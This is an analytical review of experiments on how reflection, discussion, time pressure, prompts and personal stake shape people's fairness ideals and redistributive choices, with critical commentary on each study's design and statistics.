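Kurschilgen's explanation is that reflection makes people care more about ideals they already hold, and some of his data fit this well. Stated opinions were more polarised than the choices that followed (52 against 40), as we would expect if self-interest draws people back towards the middle. When the money was real, participants who thought the largest total was right and those who favoured equality both became more selfish, but neither group moved towards the other's ideal. The first group gave up 96 tokens, rather than the 137 their opinions implied, and the second gave up 66 rather than 129.

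However, everyone in this comparison had already reflected. Kurschilgen did not ask the other deciders for their opinions, so nobody knows which ideals they held. A student might start with only a vague sense that she should be generous, settle on a principle while working through 36 cases, and then apply it consistently. Reflection would then have given her a new ideal, but the results could look the same as if she had held it all along.

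Without reflection, men and women did not differ significantly in how close they came to either ideal. The differences that appeared with reflection do not show whether reflection drives people apart, because men and women may have disagreed all along and hidden it by taking the money, or they may have come to disagree while answering the moral questions.

Deciders, like the participants in the Norwegian experiment, may also have simply wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers, and the on-screen reminder of those answers beside the real choices would have strengthened that wish. A group that stated opinions but saw no reminder would help to separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of being reminded of it.

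The samples are also small. Kurschilgen analysed only deciders who made consistent choices, which left 39 in the reflection group that received no information about peers and 44 in the one that did. Still, polarisation increased in both comparisons. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that stating moral opinions can drive people's choices apart, but much weaker evidence about whether their ideals stayed the same.

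### Showing people their own contradictions

Andersson and colleagues tested a kind of reflection that seems more likely to produce agreement. They randomly assigned each of 2,295 people in Britain one of five principles for comparing income distributions. Participants could accept the principle, letting it decide which of two distributions ten strangers would receive. They then chose between eight pairs of distributions themselves, as spectators.

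Most people made choices that violated the principle they had accepted, partly because Andersson and colleagues had picked pairs that made conflicts likely. A random half of the participants then saw up to three of their conflicts and could drop the principle, change the choice, do both or do neither. The researchers call this the Socratic method.

| Principle: prefer the distribution with... | Accepted at first | Still accepted afterwards |
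|---|---|---|
| the higher lowest income | 50% | 10% |
| the larger total | 48% | 14% |
| smaller income gaps relative to the average | 28% | 5% |
| transfers from richer to poorer that lose nothing | 54% | 35% |
| more for the poorest of a group, even if the group's total falls | 41% | 13% |

People in this experiment mostly kept their choices and abandoned the principles, whereas in an earlier experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck on rules of rational individual choice, people mostly kept the rules and changed their choices to follow them.

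Andersson and colleagues count this as less disagreement because the variation in acceptance fell for every principle. But that fall was almost automatic, because variation in a yes-or-no answer is greatest when people are evenly split, and acceptance of most of the principles started near 50%. Acceptance could only go down from there, since people who rejected a principle at the start had no chance to accept it later, and people who dropped it in any one conflict were counted as having abandoned it. People converged on not letting a simple rule decide for them, which is weaker than agreeing about what is fair.

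By this measure, people remained most divided over the principle that the largest share of them stood by, since a 35% to 65% split is closer to even than a 10% to 90% split. This principle recommends moving money from richer to poorer people when nothing is lost in the transfer. It is much easier to stand by than the others because it never requires giving up part of the total for equality, or equality for a larger total. Kurschilgen's participants also moved in a common direction when those two aims coincided.

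A better test came afterwards, when everyone rated six statements about policy on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings could move either way, and a control group had not seen its contradictions. Opinions varied less in the Socratic group on all six statements, but the difference was significant only for the statement that society should aim to equalise incomes, where the standard deviation was 25.9, compared with 27.6 in the control group (p = 0.023). With six tests, one result that strong would not be very surprising even if the method had no effect.

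The narrowing was larger among the 296 people who were given the principle about the lowest income. Their opinions were significantly closer together on four of the six policies, and the standard deviation for a basic income fell from 31.7 to 26.3. Average support for equalising incomes barely changed in the full sample, rising from 54.3 to 55.4. If the narrowing is real, fewer people took extreme positions. Perhaps discovering that they had broken their own principle made them less sure of themselves, though the experiment did not test this.

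### Teaching people about the trade-off

Extreme answers may also come from people who have not understood the question. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, suspected this of surveys about health. They asked members of the public in York to choose between two health programmes:

- **Programme A** gives the richest fifth of the population 7 more years in full health and the poorest fifth 3 more years.
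- **Programme B** gives the richest fifth 3 more years. The poorest fifth gain 8 years in the first question, and the gain shrinks to 2 years by the last.

Someone who cares only about total health switches from B to A once B gives the poorest fewer than 7 years. In earlier surveys, many respondents kept choosing B until the poorest gained no more from it than from A, and some chose B even when the poorest gained less from it. Cookson and colleagues call all such answers strictly egalitarian, because they give no weight to extra health for the rich.

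In the group that used a paper questionnaire, 22 of 29 people first gave a strictly egalitarian answer. After all 29 watched an animated debate between characters with rival views, only 6 did. Nearly everyone who changed joined the people who give priority to the poor but will trade some of it for better health overall. The reported percentages imply that this camp grew from 7 to 22, so the majority held a different view after the video but was no larger than before.

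The way the video presented the debate may explain part of the move. The character who argued for combining the different views was labelled "pragmatic" and spoke last and longest, and most people ended up close to his position. The most egalitarian character was labelled "Socialist", which some viewers may have disliked, although he spoke first and got two turns. No group answered the paper questionnaire twice without watching the video, so answering a second time could also have contributed.

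Another 30 people, chosen at random, used an interactive questionnaire from the start. They moved a slider and saw what each position meant for total health and for inequality. Only 7 gave strictly egalitarian answers before seeing the video, and the other 23 were divided. Ten were willing to trade off total health against equality, 5 wanted the most health overall, and 8 favoured the rich even when this did nothing to increase total health. The slider started at the end of the scale that favoured the rich, which Cookson and colleagues suggest may have biased the answers.

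Both tools drew attention to the same trade-off, but answers clustered around a compromise after one and spread across the scale after the other. It is therefore hard to say that understanding the trade-off leads to any particular answer. The median respondent favoured the poor in both groups, valuing a small gain for the poorest fifth at 7.0 times the same gain for the richest after the video and 2.6 times after the interactive questionnaire.

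Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tried to guide people's judgements about an algorithm. In their hypothetical case, an employment agency uses predictions to decide which unemployed people get a place on a coaching programme, and white job seekers do better than Black ones. The 109 students in the experiment chose the best measure of fairness from four comparisons between the two groups.

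One half simply picked a measure. The other half answered two questions first. They decided which outcomes benefit a job seeker, with three possible answers, and whether everyone deserves the same average benefit or only the people whom coaching would get into work. Each combination of answers led to one of the same four measures. The figures that Kandul and colleagues report imply the following counts:

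| Measure to compare between the groups | Without guidance | With guidance | Expected if guided answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share who get a place | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share who get a place, among those it would get into work | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share who get a place and then find work | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The guidance may not have produced real agreement, even though 31 of 55 people ended up with the third measure and no measure had been nearly as popular before. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to that measure, so people who answered at random would have ended up there half the time.

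Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increase in the last measure, which they think best reflects the benefits to job seekers. That increase, too, is about what random answers would produce. As they acknowledge, the guided choices could reflect either indifference or an even split between people with firm but different views. The guidance clearly changed which measures people ended up with, but there is no sign that it brought their views closer together.

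People also rated the agency's decisions as similarly fair with and without guidance. They gave these ratings after choosing a measure and calculating it for white and Black job seekers, and the ratings depended mainly on how large a gap the measure showed. The share of correct predictions differed by only 5 percentage points between the two groups, whereas the share of job seekers who got a place and then found work differed by 23.

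### Talking it over

People usually discuss fairness with others, who can raise points they had not considered. Feri, Giannetti and Guarnieri (2023), in *Risk-taking for others*, studied such conversations among students in Pisa. Each student chose between two gambles on the roll of a die. The fair gamble paid the decider €6 for certain and gave a passive recipient a five-in-six chance of €6. The unfair gamble also gave the decider a one-in-six chance of another €10, but cut the recipient's chance of €6 to one in six.

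Some students chose after four minutes with the instructions. Others had four more minutes to think in silence, and the rest spent those extra minutes discussing the decision with one or two people who faced the same choice. Everyone decided privately. In the original 2017 sessions, 50% of students given no extra time chose the unfair gamble, compared with 36% after silent reflection and 26% after discussion. The difference between discussion and silent reflection was not statistically significant in a two-sided test.

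The 2022 version of *Risk-taking for others* added more sessions with silent reflection and with discussion by online chat. In the combined data, 49% chose unfairly after silent reflection and 26% after discussion. The difference is clear, but its size is still uncertain. The combined figure implies that about two-thirds of the new silent group chose unfairly, compared with 36% in 2017, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups given the same treatment.

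Discussion made people's choices more alike here, because more of them chose the fair gamble. But agreement was unusually easy in this case. The fair gamble has the larger expected total (€11 instead of €8.67), divides it more equally and leaves the recipient much better off. Someone who wants equality and someone who wants the largest total would both choose it, and the only reason to reject it is self-interest. In Kurschilgen's model, a higher moral weight brings people together in such a case, because their ideals coincide.

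Feri and colleagues also asked the students to guess what share of people in another room would choose the unfair gamble. The average guess was 44% after discussion and 55% after silent reflection. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attribute most of the effect of discussion to these expectations. If that is right, the students mainly learned from one another what was normal, and their ideals and the weight they gave them need not have changed.

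However, the students stated their expectations after they had chosen, and people often assume that others decide as they do. In the experiment by Kandul and colleagues, around 65% of the unguided students thought the measure they had picked would be the most popular. A student in Pisa who had just chosen the fair gamble may have expected more fairness from others for the same reason. The choice would then have caused the expectation, not the other way around.

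When people disagree about the ideal itself, the effect of discussion seems to depend on who takes part. Andersson and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferreira and co-authors in which discussion in randomly formed groups brought opinions about redistribution closer together, mainly because people wanted to fit in with a group they identified with. They also cite work by Grönlund and colleagues in which groups of like-minded people moved towards the population's average opinion when they had a mediator and away from it when they didn't.

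The unmediated result fits a classic experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni, which *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) summarises. Participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them alone again. Discussion moved them further in the direction the group already favoured, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. The members of each group may end up agreeing more with one another, but two groups that lean in opposite directions would move further apart.

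Effects were also mixed in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which compares participants in two larger deliberation events with control groups. Discussion brought views closer together on some issues and pushed them further apart on others. People who began with extreme opinions moved towards the middle slightly more than they would have without it.

Members of a group may also accept a joint decision without changing their own views. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to choose a principle of income distribution unanimously, knowing that their choice would determine their pay. One of the four principles was a compromise that maximized average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A student who privately prefers another principle has good reason to accept the compromise if doing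 so ends the argument. The group's decision alone would therefore not show whether anyone's ideal had changed, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer had each student rank the principles privately before and after the discussion.

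## Time to think and prompts about what to consider

People who answer questions about fairness before they divide money spend longer on the decision and are also prompted to think about fairness. Either could change what they do. With more time, a person may realise that she can keep more than she first meant to, while someone who has just read the word "fair" may change her mind immediately. Structured reflection combines extra time with a prompt, but other experimenters have varied the time without saying what to think about, or kept the time constant and varied what people were prompted to consider.

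### More time with the same decision

Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues (2018), in *Allowing for Reflection Time does not Change Behavior*, gave some participants an extra day to decide in a dictator game and in a cheating game, in which people can gain by being dishonest. These participants behaved no differently from those who had to choose immediately, but they may not have spent any of the extra day thinking about the experiment.

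In *Delaying and Motivating Decisions in the (Bully) Dictator Game*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,022 Americans online to divide 60 cents. One group could choose at once, and another had to look at the coins on the screen for 40 seconds before the controls appeared. The first group kept 35.3 cents on average and the second kept 34.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

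Earlier studies of delay in dictator games have had mixed results. Of the six that Bilancini and colleagues cite, three found no effect (including the experiment with the extra day), one found more giving and two found less. One of the last two was a field study of charitable donations in which people's urge to reciprocate faded over time, which is rather different from thinking a decision through.

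Hurrying people seems to have more effect than slowing them down, but researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. The social heuristics hypothesis holds that people cooperate by habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* sets out this view, on which deliberation lets people notice when selfishness would benefit them more. The opposite theory is that people's first impulse is to take the money and that fairness needs thought.

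Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, tested a third possibility. Participants in the United States and India made six choices about real money. In each choice, one option gave the decider and another person 10 points each. The other option varied, giving them 10 and 6, 16 and 4, 10 and 18, 11 and 19, 12 and 4, or 8 and 16, with the decider's points listed first. Some participants had to choose within 5 seconds, and others had to wait at least 15 seconds before choosing.

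Someone who wants the largest total chooses 11 points for herself and 19 for the other person over 10 each. Someone who wants equality chooses 10 each, although this costs her one point and the other person nine. A spiteful person who dislikes being behind does the same. A choice between 10 each and 10 for herself with 6 for the other person then separates the last two, because only the spiteful person would lower the other's income without gaining anything herself.

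In both countries, Capraro and colleagues classified more people as seeking the largest total in the delayed group than in the group under time pressure. The result was clear with both of their classification methods. The delayed group also had fewer egalitarians by one method and fewer spiteful people by the other. The number who maximised their own points hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.83).

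If time had mainly altered how much weight people gave fairness against their own gain, the number of selfish choosers should have changed. The result looks more like a change in the distribution people want, and it is the best evidence here that time alone can affect a fairness ideal. But the study compared people who had to hurry with people who had to wait, so hurrying could have produced the whole difference. That would fit with Andersen and Bilancini, who found no effect when they added time to an unhurried decision.

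### Does fairness itself need thought?

Hochman, Ayal and Ariely (2015), in *Fairness requires deliberation*, reached a different conclusion with the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Fifty-one Duke University students each responded to 50 offers. They believed the offers came from another participant, but a computer generated them. One group followed their gut feeling and had to answer within 2 seconds, while the other took at least 3 seconds to consider the information.

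The hurried group accepted 27% of offers that gave them a fifth of the money, compared with 7% in the other group. For offers of a tenth, the figures were 19% and 2%. Hochman and colleagues infer that self-interest comes first and that concern for fairness takes longer.

This is hard to reconcile with the findings from the United States and India. Rejecting $4 out of $20 costs the responder $4 and the proposer $16, which makes them equal but destroys the whole total. Going by those findings, people who had time to think should have rejected the offer less often, not more. The results may differ because a responder with time to think can consider what the proposer deserves for making a mean offer, whereas nobody had done anything wrong in the six choices between fixed divisions.

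The payment rule may also explain the result. The students knew that the computer would pay them for one offer picked at random from *those they had accepted*, so rejecting a poor offer raised their expected pay. Suppose a student has accepted ten offers worth $10 each, so that she expects $10. If she also accepts ten offers worth $2, her expected pay falls to $6. A purely selfish student who thought about this rule would reject every poor offer, just like one who cared about fairness. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two motives needs time.

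In another version, Hochman and colleagues let 18 students see either the amount they would get or the percentage split, but not both. The students chose the amount 78% of the time, which fits the researchers' view that people attend to their own gain first. But the same payment rule seems to have applied, and it made the amount the more useful number.

Punishment that costs the punisher money is a cleaner test. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) used a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both gain 10 cents if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 10 cents and the other gains 20. Participants could then pay a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner. They played 20 rounds, each with a new partner, and all the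 partners were computer programs.

People sometimes punish more or less at random, so Philippsen and colleagues do not simply count punishments. They use the rate at which participants punish a partner after both have cooperated, b, as a measure of indiscriminate punishment. The chance that someone who cooperated punishes a partner who did not is then

P + (1 − P)b

where P is what they call moral punishment. If people punish such partners 60% of the time and cooperative partners 10% of the time, P is about 56%.

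In a first experiment with 206 people, a 5-second time limit reduced moral punishment. In a second experiment with 508 people, a 30-second pause before the decision increased it. Both results fit the idea that fairness needs thought, although participants in the second experiment also read an instruction to think carefully about whether and how to punish.

These experimenters meant very different things by time to think:

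| Study | Decision | Time taken, quicker group | Time taken, slower group | What the slower group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochman and colleagues | Accept or reject an offer | 0.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds | Rejected more unfair offers |
| Philippsen and colleagues, first experiment | Punish or not | 2.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | Punished defectors more |
| Philippsen and colleagues, second experiment | Punish or not | 2.8 seconds | 37 seconds | Punished defectors more |
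| Capraro and colleagues | Choose between two divisions | 2.1 seconds | 23 seconds | Chose the larger total more often |
| Bilancini and colleagues | Divide 60 cents | 31 seconds | 76 seconds | No clear change |
| Andersen and colleagues | Divide money, or cheat | Immediate | One day | No change |

The Duke students who "deliberated" took 3.3 seconds on average, which would have been within the time limit for the hurried group in Capraro and Philippsen's experiments.

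### Mistakes made in a hurry

Hurried people also make more mistakes, which can look like different values. Merkel and Lohse (2019) explain this using a model in which a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until one is far enough ahead. Under time pressure, she settles for a smaller lead, so she more often picks the option she likes less, especially when the choice is close.

Suppose someone prefers the selfish option and chooses it 90% of the time when she has time to think. If time pressure lowers this to 70%, her fair choices rise from 10% to 30%. She has only become less accurate at choosing what she prefers, but a researcher might conclude that fairness is intuitive. If she had preferred the fair option, the same errors would have made selfishness look intuitive.

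This explanation fits some of Philippsen and colleagues' findings. Time pressure reduced moral punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment, as random mistakes would. Mistakes explain the Duke results less well. They should have led hurried students to reject more fair offers as well as accept more unfair ones, but the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. But the hurried group had only 18 students, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

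The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. Philippsen and colleagues cite eight papers in which people playing the ultimatum game rejected more offers when time or attention was short, or fewer after a delay. They also cite six that did not replicate this and three that found the opposite. They say it is still unclear whether cooperation is intuitive or deliberate, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Capraro.

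This evidence gives no reason to expect that a fixed amount of extra time will make people fairer. How they use the time probably depends on which considerations come to mind.

### The same pause with a different subject

Philippsen and colleagues tested this directly in a third experiment with 527 people. Everyone paused for 30 seconds before deciding whether to punish their partner. One group had to consider "whether it is profitable to punish your partner" and how it would affect their own balance. The other had to consider how fairly the partner had behaved and whether the partner deserved punishment. Both instructions are *prompts*, which are short instructions or wordings that direct attention to a consideration without adding facts about the case.

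People prompted to consider profit were less likely to punish a partner who defected when they themselves had cooperated, and more likely to punish a partner who cooperated when they themselves had defected. They also cooperated less. Nobody had to pause before choosing whether to cooperate, so the prompt about punishment seems to have affected that choice too.

The effect on moral punishment was small, at 0.03 on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small. It reached statistical significance because 527 people made 20 decisions each, and the tests seem to treat all of these decisions, more than 10,000 in total, as independent. Twenty decisions by one person are less informative than one decision by each of twenty people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

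Moral punishment did not noticeably rise or fall over the 20 rounds, but this gives little evidence of how long the effect would last, because the instruction reappeared in every round. No one rated how unfair the partners had been, so people who thought about profit may have judged a defector just as harshly and decided that punishment wasn't worth 3 cents. There was also no third group with an unguided pause, so it is unclear whether thoughts of fairness increased punishment or thoughts of profit reduced it.

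Bilancini and colleagues also had a third group, whose prompt did not mention fairness. People in this group waited 40 seconds and wrote at least 40 characters explaining their choice. The study also varied how the money was divided at the start. In one version, the dictator began with all 60 cents and could give some away. In the other, each person began with 30 cents, and the dictator could give or take.

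| Cents the dictator kept | Chose at once | Waited | Waited and wrote a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator starts with all 60 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 33.6 |
| Each starts with 30 | 34.5 | 33.3 | 30.8 |

When the coins started out equal, people who wrote a motive kept significantly less than those who chose at once and those who only waited. When the dictator started with everything, the differences were not significant. The reductions in the two versions, 3.7 and 2.5 cents, are too similar to conclude that writing works only in the first. When both versions were analysed together, writing a motive significantly reduced what people kept, but waiting did not.

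The writers also spent about 26 seconds longer on the screen than those who only waited. The extra time is unlikely to explain the result, since the 40-second wait had no clear effect. A more plausible explanation is that people who have to justify a choice look for one that is easy to justify, and equal shares need little explanation.

After dividing the money, everyone said which division people *ought* to choose, so this experiment can test whether the judgement changed along with the behaviour. Writing a motive lowered the amount people kept by an estimated 3.6 cents and the amount they thought a dictator ought to keep by an estimated 1.3 cents. The second estimate is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.1 cents to a rise of 0.4 cents. So people may have moved closer to an unchanged ideal, or their ideal may have changed nearly as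 much as their behaviour. Some people may also have adjusted their stated view to match what they had already done.

### Writing reasons for or against equal sharing

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production*, measured students' stated ideals before their behaviour. They randomly assigned 332 students at Shandong University to write down reasons why equal sharing is fair or why it is unfair. After excluding students who failed a comprehension test for the later game, they analysed 118 from the first group and 132 from the second.

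The students first answered two questions about invented workers, A and B, whose output came partly from talent, partly from effort and partly from luck. In one, A had produced 13 and B 20, and the students could divide the 33 however they liked. In the other, A had produced 16 and B 17, and the students chose from four divisions:

- **16 and 17** lets each worker keep what they produced.
- **14.5 and 18.5** rewards talent and effort but shares out the luck.
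- **13 and 20** rewards only effort.
- **16.5 and 16.5** shares everything equally.

Zhang and colleagues combined the answers into an egalitarian index. If a student gives A an amount m in the first question, her index is

½ × (1 − |m − 16.5|/16.5) + ½ × (1 if she chooses equal shares in the second question, otherwise 0)

A student who lets both workers keep what they produced in both questions scores 0.39, and one who always divides equally scores 1.

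Next the students read the rules of a *public goods game* and rated the fairness of its sharing rule from 1 to 7. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common account. The researchers doubled the total and divided it equally among the four. Each token a student contributed earned the group two tokens but returned only half a token to her. Ten tokens were worth one yuan of real money.

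The third experiment in the paper provides a rough comparison with students who had no prompt. They came from the same university and answered the same questions, and 58 of them then played the same game under the same conditions.

| | After reasons why it is unfair | No prompt (separate experiment) | After reasons why it is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian index, 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
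| Fairness rating of the rule, 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 11.9 |

(The published regression results imply the index of 0.44 for the students without a prompt, which covers all 140 in that experiment.)

The prompt changed both judgement and behaviour, since the differences between the two prompted groups in the index (p = 0.019) and in contributions (p = 0.006) are statistically significant. The difference in their ratings of the rule is less certain (p = 0.061).

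The change in stated ideals probably came mostly from a few students. Choosing equal shares in the second question adds half a point to a student's index, so the gap of 0.07 would arise if 14 more students in every 100 made that choice and nothing else differed. The spread of the scores suggests that about 6% chose equal shares after arguing against them and about 20% after arguing for them, so most students preferred another division even after listing reasons for equal sharing.

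Zhang and colleagues point out that without a neutral group they cannot tell which prompt had the effect. For the ideals, the table shows that students without a prompt had the same average index as those who argued against equal sharing, which suggests that the arguments in favour caused most of the difference. Few students supported equal shares to begin with, so arguments against them could change few minds. The answer is less clear for contributions, because the average of 10.3 tokens has a margin of error of about 1.5 either way. The students without a prompt also took part in a separate experiment, so other differences between the samples could matter too.

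The change in the students' ideals seems too small to explain the whole increase in their contributions. In the paper's first experiment, which had no prompts, students whose index was 0.1 higher contributed about 1.2 tokens more. If that relationship were causal, a change of 0.07 would raise contributions by about 0.8 tokens, but the observed increase was 2.2. The rest could have come from students being more willing to act on the same ideal, wanting to be consistent with what they had just written, or guessing what the researchers wanted.

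A contribution is also an imperfect sign of support for equal sharing. The group divides the common account equally regardless of how much each member puts in, so a student who contributes nothing ends up with more money than those who contribute. Someone who wants everyone to finish with the same amount should try to match what the others contribute, even if that is very little.

More students failed the comprehension test after arguing that equal sharing was fair (28%) than after arguing that it was unfair (21%). Because the test came after the treatment, excluding the students who failed could itself have made the two groups differ, but the effect on contributions remained when Zhang and colleagues included everyone. The experiment took place in one sitting, so we don't know whether the new answers would have lasted until the next day.

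The prompt also had no larger an effect than a change in procedure. In the third experiment, some students voted on whether their group would play the game. Without being asked for reasons, they rated the same sharing rule at 4.1 instead of 3.5 and contributed 13.1 tokens instead of 10.3.

### One question about what is right

Some prompts are only a sentence long. In *The focusing and informational effects of norms on pro-social behavior*, Krupka and Weber (2009) distinguish two ways social norms might influence people. A norm may matter only when something draws attention to it, or it may matter more when people see others following it. Krupka and Weber found support for both. People behaved more generously after just thinking about what others do, even when they expected little generosity from others. They can hardly have been copying the behaviour they expected, so thinking about others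 must itself have made some norm harder to ignore.

In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019) gave Americans recruited online 20 cents to divide with a stranger. Just before deciding, one group had to say what they themselves considered morally right in that situation. Another group had to say what they thought their society considered morally right, and a third got no question.

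The two questions had similar effects, so the researchers combined the results. People who had answered either question gave away 30.6% of the money, compared with 21.2% for those who had answered neither. In a prisoner's dilemma with new participants, the share who cooperated rose from 32.9% to 48.0%.

In the model from the first section, if everyone thinks half is fair, a dictator who gives 21.2% has a fairness weight (β/γ) of about 3.5, and one who gives 30.6% has a weight of about 5.2. It seems natural to read the first of these results this way, because nobody had earned the money and the question contained no argument. But as in Kurschilgen's experiment, some people may have formed a new view of what is fair while answering.

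In these two experiments, there was no significant difference in what people did between those asked about their own morality and those asked about society's, though with fewer than 300 participants in each experiment, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. This is relevant to researchers who want to know a person's own ideal and might worry that asking about society would pull that person towards convention.

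Capraro and colleagues are among the few who checked whether the prompt's effect lasts beyond the next decision. In their third study, 172 people played a second dictator game, this time without a question beforehand. Those who had answered a question before the first game gave away 25.5% in the second, while the others gave away 18.0%. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is not much smaller than the 9.4 points in the first study.

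The second game was for 40 cents instead of 20, so that people would not simply repeat their first choice, but they could still repeat the share they gave. Someone who had just given half of 20 cents could easily give half of 40. A fourth study was a harder test, because participants switched between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers report that the effect carried over there too. In each case, the second game came straight after the first in a short online session, so these results show that the effect can last for minutes, but not that it lasts for days.

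The question also increased giving outside the laboratory. In a crowdfunding campaign with 1,800 people, moral nudges raised donations to humanitarian organisations by about 44%. This makes it less likely that the effect exists only in games played for a few cents, but a donation is no better evidence than a gift in a dictator game that anyone's view of what is right had changed.

### A button for leaving things alone

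In all these cases the researchers prompted people to think about profit, fairness or their own reasons. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, changed only how visible one of the options was. They recruited 206 Americans online as spectators. Each made a decision about two workers who had done the same task for 10 minutes and had then both chosen a lottery over a safe payment of 140 points. One worker had won 400 points, worth $4, and the other had won nothing.

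Half of the spectators were asked to type how many of the 400 points the loser should get, and could type zero. The other half first had to choose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and were asked for a number only if they chose the first. Both groups could choose the same divisions. The added question made the option of doing nothing more salient, without reminding anyone of the lottery or of a moral principle.

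| Given to the loser | Box only | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 38% |
| Less than half | 30% | 25% |
| Half | 42% | 31% |
| More than half, but not everything | 5% | 5% |
| Everything | 11% | 1% |

The share who left the winner with all the money tripled. The average transfer had fallen similarly in an earlier round of data collection with a slightly different procedure, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

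Careless answers can explain at most a small part of the increase. In the group with only the box, 12 people gave the loser everything, which just reverses the inequality. When Telle and Tjøtta asked the spectators for their reasons, nearly all of these 12 gave answers that two independent coders could not classify. People like them may have pressed "I do not want to redistribute" in the other group, but only five to seven of the 38 who pressed it gave unclassifiable reasons.

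Most of the 38 gave reasons of principle, for example that both workers had knowingly taken a gamble. Among all spectators, the share who gave this kind of reason rose from about 11% to about 32%. The button may have led some people to leave the money alone for other motives and then look for a principle that fitted, rather than changed their ideals. People gave their reasons after deciding, and those who redistributed nothing gave mostly the same kind of reason in both groups.

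A spectator has no money at stake, so a lower fairness weight cannot explain the result. Telle and Tjøtta consider whether the button let people avoid an awkward decision, gave them a moment to reflect, or suggested that the researchers found doing nothing acceptable. The button also saved a step, although the two groups took about equally long overall. They conclude that either people's preferences about redistribution are unstable or their choices do not directly reveal them.

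Either possibility is a problem for the spectator method. In the standard version, researchers count people who leave a lottery winner's gains untouched as libertarians. Here some of them may have been liberal egalitarians, since both workers had chosen to gamble. But whatever researchers called the people who accepted this inequality, they would have found three times as many with the button as without it.

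## The judge's stake, position and moment of judging

In 1979, Messick and Sentis asked people what someone should be paid for 10 hours of work if another person got $25 for doing the same work for 7 hours. They told some people that they had worked the 10 hours themselves, and others that they had worked only 7. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that fair pay for the 10 hours was, on average, $35.24 according to those told they had worked them and $30.29 according to those told they had worked 7.

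Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the longer worker $35.71, and paying both the same total would give $25. So the people who had worked longer asked for almost exactly the hourly-rate amount, while those who had worked less chose an amount about halfway between the two. Both groups could favour themselves just by leaning towards whichever reasonable rule suited them.

Psychologists call this a *self-serving bias*. Ordinary selfishness reflects a low fairness weight, but a self-serving bias changes the fairness ideal itself.

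### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) used a real lawsuit to study the bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One participant played the plaintiff and another the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each estimated what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. Each also guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award.

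The two then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, which determined their real pay at a rate of $1 for every $10,000. Delay cost both of them money, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Across this series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted that the judge would award almost twice as much as defendants predicted. Both sides were probably not bluffing, since a distorted guess lowered their chance of a bonus. They may have postured more in their fairness judgements, because the researchers had no correct answer to reward.

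Pairs whose views were further apart also settled less often. That alone doesn't show that bias prevents agreement, because a stubborn person might both hold one-sided views and refuse to compromise. To test this, the 1995 experiment told some pairs their roles before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and written down their judgements. According to Konow's summary in *Fair Shares* (2000), participants who learned their roles late agreed more closely about the fair settlement and the judge's award, and settled more often and sooner.

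The closer judgements are unsurprising, because people who do not know which side they are on cannot favour it. It is more interesting that these pairs settled more often, because by then they did know their roles. Their judgements apparently remained impartial after half an hour of having an interest in the outcome. The design rested on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of information.

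The effect is probably smaller than the original data suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the observed difference. Calling it a success seems a little generous, though the direction of the effect is plausible. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier studies also found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students.

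### Taking more or believing more

Konow tested what happens when the fair answer is more or less obvious, unlike in a lawsuit, where reasonable people can disagree about it. He paid students in Los Angeles to stuff letters into envelopes. In one version, both members of a pair prepared ten letters, but one earned 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45 cents. Konow stated in the instructions that this difference was completely arbitrary. Someone then divided the pair's joint earnings.

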